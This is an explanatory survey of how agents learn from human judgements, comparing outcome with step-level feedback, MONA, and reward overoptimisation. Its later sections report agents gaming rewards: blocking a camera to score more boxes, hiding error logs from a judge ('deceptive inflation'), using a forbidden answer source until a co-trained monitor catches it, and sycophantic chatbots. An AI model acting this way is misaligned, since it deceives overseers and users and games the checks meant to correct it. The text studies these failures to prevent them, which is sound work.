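A program can avoid the problem by not adding labels up. Zhang and colleagues describe *Advise*, a method from 2013 that treats labels as votes on whether an action is right. If people label correctly with probability $C$ and an action has $\Delta$ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the method gives the action a probability of

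$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}} .$$

With $C=0.8$ and $\Delta=2$, this is 94%. The agent has no bonus to collect, so it has no reason to loop.

### Checking a solution line by line

Researchers have compared the two kinds of feedback more directly on language models that solve mathematics problems. The written solution is the run, and each line is a step. *Outcome supervision* is feedback on the final result, and *process supervision* is feedback on each line.

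*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used primary-school word problems. A program labelled outcomes by checking the final number. People labelled the process by marking the first major mistake, which produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, while a model trained to imitate complete human solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning differed much more. Among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained an error, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One solution found the correct number of face masks by claiming that there are two days in a day. Outcome labels are therefore efficient when only the answer matters, since they take a few characters per problem instead of a full solution.

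Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. When the attempts came from the same language model, the outcome-trained reward model led to wrong answers on 14.8% of problems and the step-trained one on 14.1%. The reasoning error rates were 4.4% and 3.5% respectively, a gap much smaller than the disagreement between the people who checked the reasoning. The step-trained model started from the weights of the outcome-trained one, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

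The outcome-trained model had in effect learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer. *TIPS*, a method in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), uses a similar effect deliberately. It rewards a model only for predicting whether a solution is correct, and the model also gets better at checking individual steps.

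Whether whole-run judgements train agents as well as per-step labels depends on how reliably bad steps lead to bad outcomes. In mathematics they usually do, but Uesato and colleagues expect the link to be weaker elsewhere, because undesirable behaviour can lead to highly rated outcomes. A drive could likewise be rated highly for arriving early, even if the car did so by weaving through traffic.

### A larger comparison

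Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clearer advantage for step labels on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems and beat an outcome-trained model however many solutions each chose from. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model.

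The training sets were different, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test on smaller models. The large step-trained reward model gave all the labels in place of human judges, marking the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. Step labels still did better, whether there was one solution per problem or 200. The two methods used the same number of solutions but different numbers of labels.

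Part of the advantage may come from the model scoring a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. If ten steps each have a probability of 99%, the solution scores 90%. If one of them falls to 10%, the score drops to 9%, while the sum of the probabilities would fall only from 9.9 to 9.0. A return in reinforcement learning is a sum of rewards, so many good steps can outweigh a bad one.

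The people who labelled solutions stopped at the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues argue that this takes about as much effort as judging the whole solution, because without an answer key, a person has to look for the first mistake in either case. The same reasoning favours marking the faulty stretch of a drive over just rejecting the drive. It applies less well when the outcome is obvious at a glance but the cause is not, as when a robot falls over.

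Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, so their result doesn't show that step labels train a better agent. Uesato and colleagues trained their language model further against each kind of reward model. The final answers were wrong 12.7% of the time with outcome labels and 12.9% with step labels.

Individual steps are also harder to judge when an agent browses the web or controls a robot. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut for agents than in mathematics, so methods have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. The resulting step reward is an outcome judgement that a program has divided among the steps. It can make learning faster, but no person has judged the step itself. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against relying on learned step scores as the main reward, because a model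 trained on them can exploit their errors.

### When scores for whole runs are enough

In theory, step rewards needn't have much of an advantage. Jia and colleagues consider a fixed collection of $|D|$ runs in which each run has only a total score. A program fits step rewards to the scores by least squares. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its error in predicting the return of a policy $\pi$ is at most of the order of

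$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|D|}},$$

where $H$ is the length of a run and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. $C$ measures how well the recorded runs cover the new policy. If no combination of state and action is more than twice as common under the new policy as in the records, $C$ is at most 2.

Earlier analyses often compared the probabilities of entire runs, which gives much larger ratios than comparing single steps. Suppose the recorded agent chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, the new agent always picks the first action, and the choice has no effect on the next state. Each step the new agent takes is then only twice as likely as it was under the recorded agent, but its full sequence of actions is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely.

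Covering single steps is enough, even though errors can cancel within a run, as they can when steps A and B always occur together. When many recorded runs pass through the same state and then continue differently, the errors before and after that state can't cancel in all of them. The resulting mismatches show up in the scores, so the program can correct them.

The condition on $C$ excludes the hard cases. For example, if the recorded drives never include a lane change without a burst of speed, $C$ is infinite for a car that weaves at a constant speed. Even with good coverage, the number of runs the guarantee requires grows with the cube of run length.

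*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to agents that collect their own runs. If one fixed mixture of situations can cover whatever any policy might do, learning from total scores needs at most about $H$ times as many runs as a comparable method with step rewards. But the paper also constructs two-step tasks with $d$ features where about $d^2$ runs are enough if the agent sees both rewards, while the number it needs grows exponentially with $d$ if it sees only their sum.

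They also warn that a program that fits a reward model before looking for a promising policy can get stuck, because that policy may never produce the runs that would reveal the model's error. The warning is relevant to reward repair because ITERS and PBRR both fit the reward first. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the reward model and the action values together, favouring combinations that fit past scores and still predict a high return.

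### Do people compare results or decisions?

All this theory assumes that people's judgements reflect the sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) questions this for short clips. It proposes that people compare *regret*, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. In the study, the regret model described real human choices better than the usual return model and led to better learned rewards.

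In a constructed example, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both clips have a return of −2, so the return model predicts an even split in people's preferences. The advantage over the best policy, $A^*$, is 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away, because a step away loses one point itself and another for the extra step needed to get back. The regret model applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the summed advantages, 0 and −4, and predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

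*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when people choose by regret but the program assumes they choose by return. The program then learns $A^*$ and treats it as the reward. By the identity above, perfectly learned advantages would still lead to the right policy. But they depend on how the environment works, so they may be wrong if the task changes.

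Judgements of whole runs mostly avoid this ambiguity. If actions have predictable effects and there is no discounting, the advantages in a stretch of behaviour add up to

$$\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)=G(\tau)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})-V^*(s_{\text{start}}),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$. Two complete runs from the same starting state have the same $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$, and nothing more to gain at the end. The difference in regret is then exactly the difference in return, so both models predict the same choice. Chance can separate them again. A reckless overtaking manoeuvre that happens to succeed may have a high return, but a viewer who judges decisions will still object to it.

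### Equal labels or equal time

A fair comparison has to hold something equal, such as the number of labels or the number of drives, and the choice affects the result. Forty labels are enough for every step of one forty-step drive or for one verdict on each of forty drives, so people who judge whole drives watch forty times as much driving for the same number of labels. If the number of drives is equal instead, as in the small-scale test by Lightman and colleagues, the people who label steps provide far more information.

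Few studies give each type of feedback the same amount of human time. White and colleagues did, but only for ratings and comparisons of short clips. The Deep TAMER trainers could react while the game went on, so they gave around 67 signals a minute, nearly five times the rate at which White and colleagues' volunteers rated clips. The tasks were different and a quick reaction may be worth less than a considered rating, so this comparison is only a rough guide to speed.

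*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz et al., 2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. Several kinds worked well across ten simulated environments. But a program generated all the feedback, so the experiments can't show which kind people give most quickly or accurately.

No published experiment seems to have compared agents trained on whole-run judgements with agents trained on per-step labels, using the same control task and equal amounts of people's time. There is even less evidence about which works better when the starting reward is wrong.

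### Approving each step in advance

Step judgements can also limit which plans an agent has an incentive to make. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction, which could gain by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead evaluate each action, and the agent gets no credit for later evaluations, it no longer gains by steering them.

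Farquhar and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an action at step $t$ to increase the whole return from then on. MONA adjusts it to increase only

$$r_t+b(s_t,a_t),$$

where $b$ is an overseer's approval of the action. The overseer considers where the action is likely to lead, but the agent never learns from what actually happens later.

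In one test, an agent was supposed to push a single box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the run. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. Under MONA, the agent pushed in only one box, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and the overseer had no reason to approve it. The overseer didn't have to recognise the trick, because blocking the camera earned no credit for the later boxes.

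The drawback is that the agent can't discover a good long-term plan by trial and error unless the overseer approves the steps that lead to it. In the invented driving task, moving out early to pass a slow lorry earns no extra reward at that moment. A car trained with MONA would learn to do it only if the overseer understood why it helps. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from doing something harmful that looks good to the overseer and earns reward within a single step.

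The overseers in these tests were programs and language models, so the amount of work human overseers would have to do is unknown. A person would have to approve a great many actions, or enough of them to train a model that predicts the remaining approvals.

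## Can the agent learn to please its judges instead of doing the task?

A model that predicts people's approval spares them from judging every run, but it also gives the agent something new to exploit. Under ITERS, a weaving car loses points because a network predicts that a viewer would mark the weaving. The car can avoid this penalty by keeping its lane, or by weaving in a way that the network doesn't recognise or the viewer doesn't notice. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever earns the highest return.

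Three different errors can make a bad run look good. Write $\hat G$ for the value that the learned model gives a run, $G_{\text{seen}}$ for the value a judge would give it after watching, $G_{\text{full}}$ for the value the same judge would give it with complete information, and $G$ for its true return. Then

$$\hat G-G=\underbrace{(\hat G-G_{\text{seen}})}_{\text{model error}}+\underbrace{(G_{\text{seen}}-G_{\text{full}})}_{\text{missing information}}+\underbrace{(G_{\text{full}}-G)}_{\text{misplaced approval}}.$$

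A network that has only learned about weaving past lorries may make a model error by predicting no marks for weaving on an empty road. A viewer who watches a replay from above lacks information about how hard the car brakes. Even with complete information, a viewer who enjoys fast driving may approve of a drive that frightens the passengers.

The form of the corrective term limits how much an agent can gain from a model error. ITERS only subtracts points, so an agent that escapes the penalty just gets the uncorrected proxy reward, provided the network never predicts a negative number of marks. PBRR and residual reward models can also add points, so an agent may find behaviour that earns a bonus no judge would have given. Cao and colleagues kept their correction between −1 and 1, but a false bonus of 1 point per step would still add 40 points to a 40-step drive.

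### Errors in the learned model

When an agent trains against a fixed learned reward, its score on that reward almost always keeps rising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the agent's performance, judged by people's real preferences, improves at first and then often declines. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*, and it may be why PBRR's glucose controller eventually got worse with longer training.

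Fresh feedback helps because the judges see the behaviour that the learned reward scored too highly. In the four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gap between the learned reward's scores and the simulated judge's scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, models that had moved far from their starting point received negative scores from the judge. By the fourth, models that restarted from the original each round kept positive scores even at that distance. Averaging the reward models from all the rounds did not significantly improve on using the latest one.

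Another remedy is to keep the agent close to behaviour that people have already judged. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the learned reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the starting ones. A larger $\beta$ allows more change. For a language model, the best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The same rule holds for whole runs if actions have predictable effects.

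This limit suits an agent that already behaves acceptably, but it can preserve the fault that a corrective term is meant to remove. Suppose a car drives calmly in 1% of its runs and weaves in the rest, and the repaired reward gives every calm drive 1 point more than a weaving one. With $\beta=1$, the share of calm drives rises only to about 3%, and with $\beta=3$ to 17%. A designer could instead measure the distance from a better-behaved reference policy. Two of the methods tested against PBRR in simulation did this, and they still needed more comparisons than PBRR on most tasks.

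### A failure the judge can't see

New feedback doesn't help if the judge lacks the same information in every round. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that installs two pieces of software while a judge reads only the log. Installing the first piece earns 1 point. The second earns 10 more if it works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but hiding a failure this way loses 1 further point because the judge would object to it.

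If the second installation fails and the failure is hidden, the log shows only that the first one worked. It would look the same if the agent had never attempted the second. Suppose the judge thinks these two explanations are equally likely. A run with a hidden failure is worth −5 points and a run with no second attempt is worth 1, so the judge values the run at their average, −2.

| | Value to the judge | True value |
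|---|---|---|
| Both installations work | 11 | 11 |
| Second fails, error visible | −4 | −4 |
| Second fails, error hidden | −2 | −5 |
| Average if errors are visible and half the attempts fail | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average if errors are hidden and half the attempts fail | 4.5 | 3 |

The agent therefore learns to hide its errors. This lowers the true value by half a point, but the judge overrates the result by 1.5 points. Lang and colleagues call this behavior *deceptive inflation*. The agent benefits from it until the judge thinks there is more than a 5 in 6 chance that a silent log conceals a failure.

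Making judges more suspicious can cause a different problem. Suppose the second installation has only a 10% chance of working, and the judge is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best plan is to stop after the first installation, which is worth 1 point, but the judge values the resulting log at −4.4. The judge correctly values an open attempt at the second installation at −2.5 on average. The agent therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*. They prove that if a given run always produces the same observations, a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't truly best must show at least one of these two faults when compared with any truly best policy that doesn't look best to the judge.

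One remedy is to include the judge's limited view in the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this on four toy cases in which ordinary training had chosen the wrong policy. Their program knew exactly what the simulated judge believed after each log, and it found the best policy in three cases, one of them by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the judge's choices couldn't show that one was worth more than the other. In practice, a program would also have to find out what each judge believes about the parts they can't see.

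Showing judges more of the run is more direct. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, using three small language models that could use a forbidden source of correct answers while searching for information. Before training, the models used it in less than 1% of cases. After training on outcomes alone, all three used it nearly every time.

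The researchers then had another language model, the monitor, read the whole run and report any deception. A separate checker reviewed each report, and the reports it confirmed reduced the agent's reward. When the monitor stayed fixed, the agents still used the forbidden source in 25% to 97% of cases. When the monitor kept training alongside the agent, use fell to practically zero, even when the monitor was smaller than the agent. The agents also answered more questions correctly without the forbidden source than they had before training.

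A full record is evidently not enough if the monitor can't keep up with the agent. When Li and colleagues removed the checker's test of whether quoted evidence appeared in the record, the checker accepted about half of the false reports, and the agent went back to using the forbidden source. Language models did all the monitoring during training, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would cope with the same records. MONA avoids some of this monitoring because an agent that blocks a judge's view gets no credit for later rewards.

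### When people approve of the wrong behaviour

People with a complete view can still reward something other than the designer's goal. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in the update's training.

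OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings may have caused the problem together with other changes in the update, including those related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not estimate how much each change contributed.

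OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company trains its models, so it is unclear exactly what was new about the feedback signal.

Rating a chat answer is only partly comparable to judging an agent's run. The rating covers one reply and comes from the person it was written for, who may enjoy being agreed with. Someone judging a simulated drive sees a whole sequence of actions and expresses no opinions that the car could agree with. In both cases, training can increase whatever people reward, including behaviour the designer didn't want.

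Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta measured such a trade-off directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained a model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart, which only about 0.1% of replies receive. They then trained chatbots with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 on this prediction, alongside 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and tested each chatbot on at least a million live prompts.

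| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about three more hearts per 10,000 replies. Both chatbots became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart when a conversation is ending, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot with the higher weight therefore sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily and kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

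This combines two kinds of error. People gave more hearts, so they approved of part of the change. But the reward model had also learned to reward goodbyes in conversations that weren't over.

Han and colleagues used a KL penalty to limit policy change, but the model still learned to repeat goodbyes. Lowering the weight on predicted hearts helped more, and they saw no repeated goodbyes at 0.1. They suggest, but did not test, rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, so that more hearts could not make up for an unhelpful answer.

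Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* why a limit on policy change can slow this kind of drift without reversing it. Suppose a language model agrees with a user's false claim in 30% of its answers, and the learned reward gives agreement 1 point more than correction. By the formula above, training raises that share to 54% with $\beta=1$ and to 90% with $\beta=3$. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the shares would be 3% and 17%. A model that already corrects the user almost every time therefore changes much less.

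Several rounds of training can bypass the limit. If each round uses $\beta=1$ but measures change from the previous round's policy, three rounds with the same reward also bring agreement to 90%. Measuring change from the original policy in every round prevents this.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level. In this example, the penalty is exactly 1 point. As with the penalty in ITERS, someone has to notice the fault and find a way to detect it before the penalty can correct it.

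Other work from 2026 disputes how much of the sycophancy in language models comes from human preferences.

- *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy on factual questions at each stage of training. In two open models, most of the increase came before training on preferences. That training added 7.2 percentage points in one of them and nothing in the other.
- *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.
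- *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement to measurement. If a model changes its answer after a user objects, the objection may have had a strong effect, or the model's answer may not have been very firm to begin with.

A bias in people's judgements can produce sycophancy, and Shapira and colleagues found drift in every configuration they tested. But sycophancy in a model doesn't prove that its judges were biased.

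OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. This could help when approval fades after a few days, but Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict from a reply.

### Evaluation that stays out of training

If people approve of the wrong behaviour, more of the same feedback won't reveal the mistake. Before releasing its update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, so a model trained on those ratings could be expected to do well. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but it released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

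A reward model that predicts approval accurately doesn't necessarily favor correct answers either. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart model's average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. But Han and colleagues found that the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

Li and colleagues show that a separate evaluation can reveal deception that a rising task score hides. In one of their tasks, a language model played a professional who had made a mistake or was pursuing a hidden goal, and a user asked about it. Training on outcomes raised one model's average task score from −1.7 to 1.8. A different language model, which took no part in the training, judged that the share of deceptive runs had risen from 88% to 93%. Its verdicts agreed with human ones on 93% of the 480 samples that people checked.

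For the driving agent, a separate evaluation could include counts of crashes and hard braking, and judgments from new viewers who have a fuller view of the drives than the original viewers had. These results must also not be used to choose the shaping weight. If a designer tries twenty weights and keeps the one with the best evaluation, the evaluation has become part of training and may overrate the selected agent. That agent then needs a test that played no part in selecting it.

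An evaluation can still miss a fault that nobody thought to measure. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI committed to blocking future releases if testers' impressions are bad, even when user tests look good.
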